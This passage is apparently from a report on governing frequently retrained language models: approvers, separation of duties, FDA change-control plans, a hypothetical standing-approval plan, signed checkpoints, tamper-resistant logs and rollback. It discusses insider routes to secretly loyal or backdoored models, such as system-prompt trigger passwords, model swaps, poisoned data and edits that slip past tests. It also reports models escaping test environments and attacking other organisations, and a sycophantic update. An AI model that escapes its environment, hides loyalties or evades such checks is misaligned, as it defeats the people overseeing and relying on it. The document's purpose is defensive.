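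| Safety officer or committee | The remaining risk is acceptable | Mostly summaries that other people prepare | Poor for each update, good for major changes |
| Automatic test | The scores are within the limits | Only what its tests measure | Unlimited, until someone edits the test |
| Outsider | The model meets a standard that the developer does not control | Whatever the developer or the law provides | Poor, and often without any power to refuse |

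The training team should still sign. Its members know best what they changed, and a signed description gives investigators something to compare with the actual change. But a dishonest engineer will sign a false description, so this signature identifies who is responsible but doesn't prevent a bad update.

A separate release team can check some facts for itself, such as whether the file's fingerprint matches the one on the test results. If each review takes an hour, 34 updates a week require only 34 hours of work. But the updates arrive day and night, and covering all 168 hours of a week takes at least five people working 40 hours each, which a large developer can afford. An hour is enough to check test results and a short list of changes, but not to investigate a new reward function.

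Committees scale much worse. Five people who each spend an hour on every update would use 170 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs, and would have to hold some meetings at night. A safety officer or committee is better suited to less frequent decisions, such as approving a new reward function or setting the tolerances for the automatic tests. Seniority also helps with these decisions, because the approver may have to refuse something an executive wants.

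Of the possible approvers, only an automatic gate can reject every update with a bad test result, however quickly updates arrive and without career pressure. But it also approves updates with flaws that its tests don't measure, as OpenAI's did in April 2025. Its owners effectively decide what it will approve when they choose the tests and thresholds, so a company that lists "automatic gate" as the approver should also record who owns the gate.

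The case for having an outsider sign off on updates starts with the developer's financial incentives. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with OpenAI's decision to shelve the model but argues that no private company should be making that decision. The company with the best model gains customers, and some users responded to the decision by promising to switch to Anthropic. Even if OpenAI stays careful, a competitor may not. OpenAI also plans to build later versions on the same base model, and the public has to take its word that it will fix the faults.

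The argument for outside sign-off is strong for major releases. But an outsider who had to examine every frequent update would either stop the update cycle or approve without looking. For these updates, outsiders are more useful for checking whether the internal approval process works. They can sample past updates and confirm that the named approvers saw the evidence and sometimes refused. Outsiders are also the only possible approvers who don't answer to the chief executive, which matters most if the insider threat is an executive.

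### Whether an internal signer is free to refuse

An approver who can't realistically refuse an update adds little protection, even with the formal authority to do so. Several accounts from 2026 suggest that refusing was difficult at OpenAI. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 of its launches, resigned and argued that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

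The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed executives to warn them about security, months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. Executives told them the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees were not refusing to approve an update, but an approver who asked for more time would have faced the same deadline.

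Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their October 2026 letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They write that the company dismissed them from its safety and alignment staff, and that this has made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They consider both the freedom to disagree and clear internal procedures to be safety mechanisms.

These accounts come from people in dispute with the company or from reporters relying on insiders, and they don't show how often staff objected successfully. Beaumont attributes the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra to concerns that researchers raised, which suggests that objections sometimes prevailed. A company could provide better evidence by publishing how many updates its approvers refused and how many of those refusals a superior reversed. It could also allow only people outside the product's chain of command to dismiss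 or demote an approver.

### Named roles in the safety frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks describe how developers will assess and limit severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve of them. All twelve contained some provision for accountability. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and nine covered the timing or frequency of evaluations.

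Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the version METR compared, gave the main decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic has since replaced it. Version 2.2 required a full assessment when a model had become notably more capable, as roughly measured by a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The six-month measure accounted for small changes adding up, but a developer updating its model every five hours could ship almost 900 checkpoints in that time.

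Under the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The framework covers incremental updates if their capabilities increase unexpectedly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety rules, so these roles may change.

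OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document, to meet legal requirements, including duties to assign responsibility. OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, and lists the release of an updated model as one possible trigger. This wording allows the company to release an update without running them. The framework also lists who can propose changes to it, including the Head of Safety Systems and the Head of Preparedness. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports a dispute over whether the Head of Preparedness still has a team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says it still exists.

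Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework assigns approval to corporate governance bodies. The February 2025 version listed the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council as examples. Version 3.0, from later that year, calls for a further risk assessment when a new version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

All three companies tie their reviews mainly to capability. An update that leaves a model's abilities unchanged but alters whom it serves or how it treats people might not trigger a review. The sycophantic GPT-4o was not notably more capable than its predecessor, and a secretly loyal model need not be either. OpenAI's governance framework lists harmful manipulation, including political influence operations, as a severe risk, but one that monitoring after release may address better than evaluations before release. The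 framework therefore offers little support for a pre-release review that would catch a politically loyal checkpoint.

The frameworks can therefore establish who decides on a dangerous new ability, but they don't establish who approves ordinary updates. A developer could address this by naming one approver for every change that reaches users, regardless of its effect on capability, and a different approver for exceptions.

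### The DORA surveys and the case against heavy approval

Software engineers have good reason to be suspicious of new approval steps. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) is a long-running programme that surveys people who build and run software. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported its early findings in the book *Accelerate* (2018), based on more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organisations.

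Respondents reported how their teams approved changes, how often they deployed, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly service recovered after a failure, and what share of changes failed. Teams that needed approval from an external body, such as a manager or a change advisory board, deployed less often, took longer to deliver changes and recovered more slowly. External approval was not correlated with the share of changes that failed. Teams that used peer review, or had no approval process at all, performed better overall.

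DORA returned to the question in 2019 with a survey of about 1,000 people. Respondents whose organisations required this kind of formal external approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, and DORA again found no evidence that such approval reduced failures.

The surveys rely on people's reports about their own teams, and they show only correlations. Poor performance may lead to heavier approval, as when a company creates an approval board after bad outages. Even so, defenders of heavy approval would expect it to reduce failures, and two surveys found no sign that it did.

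A stronger reply is that DORA measured speed and outages, not deliberate tampering. In these surveys, a change fails if it degrades the service and someone has to repair it. A secret loyalty that works as its author intended causes no outage, so it would count as a successful change. The lack of correlation between external approval and failures therefore can't show whether approval deters or catches sabotage. A company might reasonably accept slower updates in exchange for protection that DORA didn't measure.

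*Accelerate*, by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, recommends a light form of separation in which someone other than the author reviews every change and only an automated process puts changes into production. Its evidence against approval by a distant board that doesn't understand the changes is much weaker when applied to review by a knowledgeable second person. For language models, that person also needs test results, because a model trained on approved inputs can still behave in ways nobody approved.

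### How frequent requests become routine assent

Even a knowledgeable reviewer can stop paying attention. Suppose one update in a thousand is malicious. At 34 updates a week, a reviewer who sees all of them gets a malicious one about every 29 weeks. If he approves everything unread, he is right 99.9% of the time and never delays a colleague. He may never find out that he missed a hidden change, but colleagues complain at once about every delay, so he learns to approve faster.

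Requiring more signatures can weaken review, because each of four signers can assume that the other three have read the evidence. An insider who knows the routine can also submit a change when reviewers are likely to be tired, such as at four in the morning or as the last of several urgent repairs. Small updates get the least attention, but after its April 2025 model update OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

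A developer can measure how attentive reviewers are by sending them planted bad updates. The release system has to block planted checkpoints from being served whatever the reviewer decides, and the reviewer must not be able to recognise them in advance. A reviewer who gets one a week and catches all 13 in a quarter has shown, at 95% confidence, that he catches at least 79% of updates like them. This is weaker evidence about subtler attacks, but it distinguishes a reviewer who checks updates from one who approves everything. Regular planting also makes bad updates common enough for reviewers to expect them.

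The other remedy is to ask people for fewer decisions. Human approval adds little if the reward function, filters and settings are unchanged and every automatic test passes. Human review is more useful when an input has changed, a test has failed or a tester has objected.

### Evidence that travels with each update

When a person does have to decide, the quality of the decision depends on the information available. Jiang and colleagues want developers to log each change, who approved it, when it took place and how it affected later behaviour. They also propose standard release criteria and evidence, so that updates can be compared, reviewed and reversed, and would allow a release only when the developer is ready to roll it back.

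OpenAI's procedures suggest two further items, the dissent report and a justification for accepting the model's risks. In its governance framework, OpenAI commits to documenting this justification, including foreseeable conditions under which it might fail. For a frequently updated model, such a condition could be a new reward signal or a shift in what users ask for.

Applied to the April 2025 update, a package with these items could have fitted on one page:

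| Item | Entry for the GPT-4o update |
|---|---|
| Changes to inputs | New reward from thumbs ratings; changes to memory and data |
| Main evidence for release | Good offline results; users in the A/B test liked the model |
| Overlap with training | User ratings appear in both the reward and the A/B test |
| Known risks without a test | Sycophancy |
| Objections | Some expert testers say the behaviour feels slightly off |
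| Approver | One named person |
| Way back | Previous version; full rollback takes about 24 hours |

The problems in this table are easier to see in hindsight, but OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The deployment process did not yet incorporate this work. An approver who saw the overlap, the missing test and the testers' objection together would have had a much stronger reason to wait.

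The training team should not assemble the package, because an insider could leave out the change that matters. The release system can collect most of it directly: the differences between the old and new inputs, the test results, including failed attempts, and the file fingerprints. Trainers then add their reasons, and testers enter objections that trainers can't delete. A program can fill in the routine parts within a five-hour cycle, but a person can't write a careful dissent that quickly. A developer would therefore have to reserve dissent reports for changes to the inputs and for full reviews.

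Even with a complete package, the approver depends on the tests behind it. If no test detects a narrow loyalty and its author has described the change as routine, the package will show nothing wrong. It will still preserve the exact inputs, the author's false explanation and the names of the people who accepted it, which investigators would need if the loyalty were discovered later.

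## Approving a range of updates in advance

A developer that ships 34 updates a week can avoid 34 signatures by using a standing approval, which permits a defined range of updates in advance. Updates within that range can reach users without a new human decision. Similarly, an office manager might let staff buy anything under £100 from listed suppliers and sign only for exceptions. The approver decides beforehand what may change in the model, how the developer must test it and which results are good enough. A program then checks each update against those limits.

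The best-documented precedent comes from medical regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including software, before companies may sell them. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs another submission, which is awkward for AI software that manufacturers improve by retraining. In 2019 the agency proposed letting manufacturers submit planned changes along with the device, and a US law of December 2022 gave these "predetermined change control plans" a legal basis. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts a plan should contain, and the August 2025 edition keeps them.

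### The three parts of an FDA plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test. The description also states how often updates will happen, whether they will install automatically, and whether they will go to every device or only to particular hospitals or patients. Every change must keep the device within its intended use. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) gives the example of a tool that examines skin lesions. A plan could let the manufacturer extend it to more smartphones with good enough cameras, but offering it directly to patients would need a new submission.

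The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The manufacturer has to set the pass mark in advance and keep the test data away from the people developing the model. The FDA also asks what would prevent someone from maliciously adding or deleting data to influence the model. Tests should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, so that small declines don't add up unnoticed. If an update fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the update. It may repeat the test only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, which prevents it from rerunning the test until the update passes.

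The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows why the combined effect matters, since each change in it had looked beneficial on its own.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's. If the original detected 95% and the margin were two percentage points, the manufacturer would have to show that every later version detected at least 93%. If a retrained model reduces false alarms and stays within the margin, the manufacturer can release it to hospitals without another submission to the FDA.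 In a second scenario, the retrained model also predicts instability before it begins. The manufacturer would need a new submission to advertise this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

Manufacturers have updated products this way. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease without invasive procedures. The retrained model had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. It also had to perform no worse than the previous version, within a margin, for subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets.

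### Automatic updates and departures from the plan

The FDA will consider plans that let software update a device automatically. It acknowledges that these plans are more complex, suggests that manufacturers define boundaries for the automatic changes, and recommends discussing the plans with the agency first. Jha confirms in *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* that the 2025 edition still covers such updates, which the agency also calls "continuous learning". The agency's term is broader than continual learning in the strict sense, because it includes software that trains, tests and installs a finished version without human involvement.

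Each plan has a title and a version number, which the FDA cites in its letter authorising the device. If the manufacturer later applies to make a change outside the plan, it should summarise the changes it has already made under the plan, so that the agency knows what the current device does. Manufacturers often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a plan, the law requires them to compare the new device with the version the agency reviewed, not one since changed under the plan. A changed version can be used for comparison only after the agency has cleared it in a later submission. The reviewed version works like an approved reference, because a company cannot gradually shift the standard through updates that nobody outside it has reviewed.

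If a manufacturer does not or cannot follow its plan, for example because a retrained model misses the pass mark, releasing a significant change anyway would probably require a new submission. The FDA warns that departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell across state lines and allows the agency to seek its seizure or a court order. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new submission, so the manufacturer can make updates but cannot widen its own limits.

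This separates duties between the FDA and the manufacturer, but it does less to separate them among people within the manufacturer. Federal quality rules require manufacturers to review and approve design changes, but the law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that the 2024 guidance does not explain how these rules apply to changes made under a plan. An engineer who both retrains a device and controls its tests could follow the plan on paper and still release something the FDA would have refused.

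### How many devices have a plan

Few AI medical devices have a predetermined change control plan, although the counts disagree. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found plans for 43 of them, or 5.4%, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024 alone, or one in six, the highest share in any of these counts. The consultancy Innolitics counted 30 among 295 devices from 2025. Those two counts add up to 58 plans in two years, compared with 43 in three, so the counts must use different data or definitions. Double counting might explain part of the gap, because some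 authorisations refer to plans from earlier submissions. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) found references to plans in 12 of 86 authorisations, and one of the 12 referred to a plan that the FDA had already cleared.

No authorised device is publicly known to learn continuously. When the FDA published its 2024 guidance, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change by themselves. The 2026 accounts by Eglovitch and Innolitics mention no exception. The permission for automatic updates therefore shows what a regulator is willing to consider, but there is no record yet of how well it works.

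Dabek and colleagues could not identify what keeps manufacturers from using plans. Ropes & Gray had warned that a plan takes substantial work in advance, that manufacturers could not be sure which changes would qualify, and that updates might not arrive any sooner. Figures from Innolitics suggest another reason. For some changes to its own device, a manufacturer can use a shorter procedure called a Special 510(k), which took a median of 29 days, compared with 170.5 days for a traditional submission. A manufacturer that expects one update a year may prefer a 29-day review to planning the change years ahead. A developer on a five-hour cycle could produce 139 checkpoints in 29 days, so low use by device makers is weak evidence against standing approvals for language models. But because device makers use plans so little, the precedent also provides little evidence about approving dozens of updates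 a week.

### The European rule for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring and credit scoring. The provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, and must repeat it after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after release do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

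The Act is more explicit than the FDA's guidance about systems that keep learning, but it gives far less detail on what a plan should contain. It also separates duties less. For most uses it lists as high-risk, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so the same company can write the limits, approve them and make the changes.

Providers have not yet needed to rely on this exception. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). General-purpose language models have separate rules unless someone builds them into a high-risk system.

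### An illustrative plan for a five-hour cycle

The plan below is hypothetical. In it, a developer retrains a coding assistant every five hours on users' reactions, and the approved reference model refuses 99% of harmful requests.

| Part | Rule | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted data | Only interactions from users who agreed to training; no account supplies more than 0.01% of the records | Data steward |
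| Reward function and settings | Fixed; a program checks their digital fingerprints before every training pass | Head of model behaviour |
| Drift limits | Refusals no more than 0.5 points below the approved reference and never below 98.5%; similar limits on other measures | Evaluation team |
| Automatic promotion | A program serves a checkpoint only if every test shows it is within the limits; a missing result counts as a failure | Release team |
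| Daily review | One person compares replies, reads the log and signs for another day | Reviewer from outside the other teams |
| Full review | Every four weeks, experts spend two days on one checkpoint, which becomes the approved reference if it passes | Safety committee |
| Automatic stop | Updates stop after three failures in a row, a fingerprint mismatch or a missed daily signature | Security team |

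The training team owns none of the seven parts. It can propose a new reward function or data source, but using one without approval would trigger the stop.

At full speed, the developer makes about five updates a day and 134 in four weeks. People make seven short decisions a week and one long decision every four weeks, instead of signing 34 updates a week. The daily reviewer gets better evidence than someone who signs each update, because five small changes together are easier to notice than any one of them. The reviewer could compare answers to the same requests from the current checkpoint, the previous day's checkpoint and the approved reference, without knowing which is which. But a fault that no test measures could affect users for a day or more before anyone looks for it.

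The fixed minimum keeps the reference from slipping a little at each full review. A good result on one measure also cannot make up for a bad result on another. *RADE* argues for the same principle in deployed systems generally, with budgets for severe harms that a developer may not exceed in return for more useful answers.

Updates continue during the two-day full review, so the served model is nine or ten updates ahead by the time the committee decides. The committee's approval covers only the checkpoint it examined. If the developer made the newest checkpoint the reference, those unexamined updates would become part of the baseline. The program should therefore adopt the examined checkpoint as the reference and immediately compare the served model with it.

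Updates stop if a reviewer misses a signature, because a reviewer's absence or overwork should not count as consent. Stopping does little harm, since users keep the current checkpoint and miss only the next improvements. But if the current checkpoint is faulty, the developer also has to restore an older one.

The three-failure rule allows for chance failures. If each good checkpoint independently has a one-in-five chance of failing the tests, three good checkpoints in a row will fail slightly less than once every four weeks. Stopping after a single failure would halt updates almost every day.

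Past failures give some idea of what this plan would catch. The fixed-reward rule would have caught the April 2025 update to GPT-4o before training began, even though OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, because the update added a reward based on users' ratings. Composer's habit of asking questions instead of editing code developed under an unchanged reward function, so only a limit on how often its replies contained edits would have stopped it. Nobody would have thought to set a limit on goblin metaphors, but the daily reviewer might have noticed them, or the committee might have seen how much they had increased since the last reference.

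### Why a general model fits the precedent badly

The hospital monitor has one task and can make two main errors, missing an emergency and raising a false alarm. The manufacturer can also establish each test patient's true condition by the best available method, such as a panel of doctors. No equivalent method exists for deciding whether a chatbot has encouraged someone too much or treated one political party slightly more kindly than another, and two careful reviewers could disagree about the same answer.

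An FDA plan lists the changes that a manufacturer may make, and any other significant change falls outside it. The illustrative plan instead lists measures that may not get much worse, so it allows any change that nobody measures. The developer cannot easily adopt the FDA's stricter form, because training on live reactions is useful partly for finding improvements that nobody specified. A request to approve whatever users turn out to like would not be specific enough for the FDA. Usama and Qadir's method comes closer to the FDA's form, since the developer declares, before training an update, which kinds of request it should affect.

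New abilities are also a problem. In the FDA's example, the manufacturer noticed that its monitor had learned to predict instability and knew that this was outside the plan. A general model's intended use has no comparable boundary. If a coding assistant became better at breaking into computer systems as it learned to fix bugs, a plan that only limited declines would allow the update. The drift limits therefore need to set maximums for dangerous abilities as well as minimums for desirable ones.

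Some language models are much more like medical devices than others. Cursor's Tab has one narrow job, and users accept or reject each suggestion. A standing approval could reasonably cover changes in when Tab makes a suggestion, with separate tests for insecure code. Standing approval is a poor fit for changes to the personality of a chatbot that people consult about their health, marriages and politics. The developer of such a chatbot could limit standing approval to narrow repairs and have a person review every other change.

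### Who controls the limits

Whoever writes the limits has much of the power that the person signing each release used to have. In the illustrative plan, one edit to the limits can affect 134 updates before the next full review. An insider on the evaluation team might raise a tolerance from 0.5 to 1.5 points and say that the gate had produced too many false alarms, which might well be true. He could also leave out a test that would expose his change. A dishonest data steward could admit a source that an accomplice controls.

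Edits to the plan therefore need the separation of duties that individual updates no longer get. One person should propose the edit, someone in a different reporting line should approve it, and a third person should install it. Before doing so, the approver could check the previous four weeks of checkpoints against the old and new limits to see which rejected ones would have passed. A change in tolerance from 0.5 to 1.5, for example, is easier to judge when the approver knows it would have released three rejected checkpoints.

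Seven owners make the controls harder to tamper with but do not fix gaps in them. A narrow secret loyalty could still pass if no test covers it, although an insider would have to introduce it through approved inputs because the reward function is fixed and the data is restricted.

A standing approval makes outside control more practical. A five-hour cycle produces about 1,750 updates a year, too many for a regulator or independent auditor to examine, but an outsider could review the plan twice a year and approve any edits to it in between. *RADE* argues that operators should not set such limits alone, since looser limits make more of their products look acceptable. Depending on the field, a regulator, independent experts or the people who bear the risk could set them. *RADE* argues that operators should at least publish the limits and the reasons for them.

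Publishing the tolerances lets an insider's outside accomplices learn how large a change would be allowed. The developer can reduce this risk by publishing the limits and keeping the test prompts secret. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the testing methods and the requirements an update must meet. Even with a regulator involved, only 72% of the plans that Dabek and colleagues studied had public information on all four elements they looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how the manufacturer would notify users.

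### Learning in memory and changing the weights rarely

A developer may be able to avoid frequent weight updates, and so the need to approve them. *RADE* proposes two speeds of learning, by analogy with a theory that the brain records individual episodes quickly and absorbs general patterns slowly. New information first goes into a memory or search index outside the model. The operator watches how the system uses it, then updates the weights only with patterns that prove stable.

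Updating the weights less often would make separation of duties much easier. If the weights changed every four weeks, a two-day review would take 7% of the interval, and a committee could examine every new checkpoint before users got it, so the developer would not need a standing approval for weight updates. Between updates, the system would learn mostly through text, which a reviewer can read and an operator can delete.

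*RADE* offers a conceptual argument and no experiments, although the fixed-weight models in *Learning on the Job* did improve with a memory of written rules. It is less clear that such a memory can replace the learning Cursor wanted. Tab learned when not to make a suggestion from a very large number of small user reactions, and a few written rules might not capture what it learned. The system would also have to find and read the relevant rules for each request, which takes time in a product that responds to every user action. Cursor reports gains from frequent training but does not measure how much of them a memory could have provided, so it is unknown how much of that improvement would be lost under *RADE*'s approach.

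The memory needs its own controls. *RADE* calls for rules on who can write to it, where each item came from, which requests may draw on it and when items expire. It also recommends testing whether attackers can extract private information. An insider who plants a false item in one user's personal memory misleads only that person, but in a memory that serves everyone, an instruction to favour a company could affect every user at once, without any training, much as the unauthorised instruction in Grok's prompt did.

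A busy service might add thousands of items a day to a shared memory, too many for a second person to approve one by one, so the operator would need a standing approval for the memory. Facts from approved documents could enter automatically, while any instruction about how the model should behave would wait for a second person to approve it. These limits are easier to write than limits on weights because the reviewer can read the proposed change. A developer that can get most of the benefit of retraining from a shared memory should prefer it to retraining every five hours, and should reserve frequent weight updates for narrow products whose errors it can measure.

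## Knowing which version is running and undoing a bad update

Approving a checkpoint protects users only if the servers actually run it. An insider who cannot get a disloyal checkpoint past the tests could train it separately and replace the approved one with it. Banerjee and Aarne call this a model swap attack, and they think the most promising defence is to sign checkpoints and verify where each one came from. A developer needs the same records to undo a bad update, because it has to know which checkpoint was running at any moment and what had gone into it.

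### Hashes, signatures and logs

A cryptographic hash is a digital fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one weight in a trillion produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Two people who compute the same hash can therefore be confident that they have the same file.

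A hash does not show who approved the file, so the approver uses a private key to produce a digital signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature is genuine. A signed checkpoint has such a signature attached. If the servers require signatures from two people with separate keys, they enforce two-party control automatically.

A tamper-resistant log records the approvals in order, and each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If an insider edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41, so he has to rewrite every later entry to hide the change. He could do this if he controlled the only copy, so someone outside his team has to keep another copy, or at least the latest hash. Write-once storage, which lets a program add records but not change them, makes tampering harder.

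OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, has published a format for signing models. A signer lists the hash of every file in a release, including the weights and settings, and signs the whole list once. NVIDIA signs each model version in its catalogue this way. One reason OpenSSF gives for signing is that different teams generally train and deploy a model. *Sentry* (2025) describes Sigstore, a framework that ties each signature to the signer's login and records it in a log that others can check.

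The signed list should also cover the system prompt. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a malicious prompt could contain the password that triggers a backdoor, so an insider might need to change only one line of text to activate a backdoor already in the approved weights.

### From the approved file to the serving machine

For a developer with a five-hour cycle, the whole check could work like this:

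1. The training system writes the finished checkpoint to write-once storage and computes its hash.
2. The testers run their tests on that file and attach the results to the hash.
3. The approver confirms that the results belong to this file and signs it. Under a standing approval, the gate program signs with its own key.
4. The log records the hash, the test results, the approver and the behaviour the update should produce.
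5. Each serving machine computes the hash of the file it receives, checks the signature and the log entry, and refuses to load the file if anything is missing or different.
6. The machine repeats the check while the model is running, because someone could alter the weights after loading.

Banerjee and Aarne propose most of these measures. They want several people to authorise a deployment, and an independent check that the deployed model matches an authorised checkpoint. They would also like the repeated checks to go through hardware that enforces them. Otherwise, an insider who controls a server could program it to report the expected hash no matter which model it was running.

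The keys need as much protection as the weights. If a trainer can use the approver's key, or a server administrator can change which keys the servers trust, one person can again approve and release his own change.

Banerjee and Aarne consider direct editing of the weights a lesser threat because crude edits, such as setting weights to zero or adding noise, do obvious damage. In the 2026 experiments where models edited weights, the best edits raised accuracy, which weakens that argument. Checking a hash of the weights detects helpful and harmful edits equally well.

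Hashing a very large model takes time. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that ordinary processors become too slow to check terabyte-scale models at every stage, and proposes using the graphics processors that run the model instead. At an assumed 2 gigabytes per second, one processor would take about 17 minutes to hash a 2-terabyte checkpoint. That is acceptable once per five-hour cycle but awkward if every machine must repeat it each hour.

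### When the served file is a converted copy

Developers and hosting companies often convert a checkpoint before serving it. Quantisation, for example, stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. The converted file has a different hash, so the signature on the original does not cover it.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether outsiders could repeat the conversion and get an identical file. They examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantised open models, and none recorded enough about the software environment for outsiders to do this from the records alone. In a trial on four collections, the researchers could not reproduce any of the main quantised files from the published details. After supplying two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor. Much of the problem is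 therefore poor record-keeping, which developers can fix.

A signature on the converted file proves who made the file but not that it came from the approved weights, so a dishonest converter can sign a tampered file. Checking that the file is roughly right can also miss tampering. When Liu and Tsai allowed for ordinary differences between environments, scattered tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as harmless variation, and their statistical test did not detect a targeted edit at all.

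A developer that does its own conversions can record every setting and have a second team repeat the conversion from the approved checkpoint. It should also run the release tests on the converted file, which is the one users will get.

### Why continual learning leaves nothing to compare

Banerjee and Aarne concede that checking integrity during training is much harder, because the weights change so often that there is no stable reference hash. Batch updates such as Cursor's avoid this problem at release, because each training pass ends with a finished checkpoint that stays the same until the next one replaces it. The servers can compare the weights they are running with that checkpoint.

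In strict continual learning, the running model matches the approved file only until its first update. After that, a different hash could mean that the model has learned from a user or that an insider has replaced it. The developer could save and sign a snapshot every hour, but each snapshot would only record a model that users had already been served. Testing each snapshot before serving it would mean returning to batch updates.

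An auditor could also replay the learning by starting from the last signed checkpoint, applying every recorded update again and comparing the result with the running model. This requires training that gives exactly the same result each time, which Banerjee and Aarne consider a promising direction for research. Ordinary training varies from run to run, so an auditor who gets different weights cannot tell whether the cause is tampering or chance. Even a perfect replay would only confirm afterwards that the recorded data and rules produced these weights, not that the model was safe to use.

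### What it costs to keep the history

Banerjee and Aarne would ideally record every training step, including the weights before and after it, the data used, the random seeds and the optimiser state. They expect this to create major storage bottlenecks, and simple arithmetic supports that expectation.

A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A five-hour cycle produces 4.8 checkpoints a day, or 9.6 terabytes. Recording each step takes much more storage. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight, and developers often also keep a more precise copy of the weight itself. At four bytes each, these three values take 12 terabytes. With 2 terabytes for the gradients and 2 for the weights, the total is 16 terabytes per step. The last row of the table assumes 100 steps in each pass.

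| What the developer keeps | Size per pass | Size per day |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the finished checkpoint | 32 bytes | 154 bytes |
| Finished checkpoint | 2 terabytes | 9.6 terabytes |
| Weights, gradients and optimiser state at every step | 1,600 terabytes | 7,680 terabytes |

A developer can keep every hash and log entry permanently. It could also keep every checkpoint for four weeks, which takes about 268 terabytes, and the approved references for years. With a full review every four weeks, the references add only 26 terabytes a year. Keeping the full state at every step is impractical at this pace.

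*SciCheck* (2026), a system for verifying scientific training runs, reduces how much of a run must be stored. It builds on proof-of-learning, an earlier method in which the trainer saves checkpoints during the run, along with the data used to get from each one to the next. A verifier then reruns some of the training segments between checkpoints to see whether they end at the saved checkpoints. *SciCheck* combines the hashes of all the checkpoints in one epoch, or pass through the data, into a single hash called a Merkle root. Once the root is in the log, the trainer cannot alter any of those checkpoints undetected, because they would no longer match the logged root. The system then keeps only the segments that the verifier selects for checking.

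The same method could work for training on live users, because a verifier can re-run the training from recorded interactions without involving the users again. But spot checks miss rare tampering. If an insider altered one of 100 steps and the verifier re-ran ten at random, the chance of catching him would be 10%. If he altered one step in every pass, the chance of catching him at least once would rise to about 90% after 22 passes, or just under five days. Re-running also can't catch an insider who poisoned the data beforehand, because honest training on the poisoned data would produce the same result as the original run.

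### Who may order a rollback

Returning to an old checkpoint should be easier than releasing a new one, because every hour of delay exposes more users to the fault. One person on duty should be able to order it at any time, without waiting for a committee. But an insider could misuse this power to restore an old checkpoint that has a known weakness or contains their own hidden change. The developer can let one person return to the current approved reference checkpoint and require a second signature for any other.

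The person who orders the rollback should not be able to delete the faulty checkpoint or its logs, because investigators will need them. Updates should also stop until someone else approves restarting them, because the next pass could otherwise bring the fault back within five hours.

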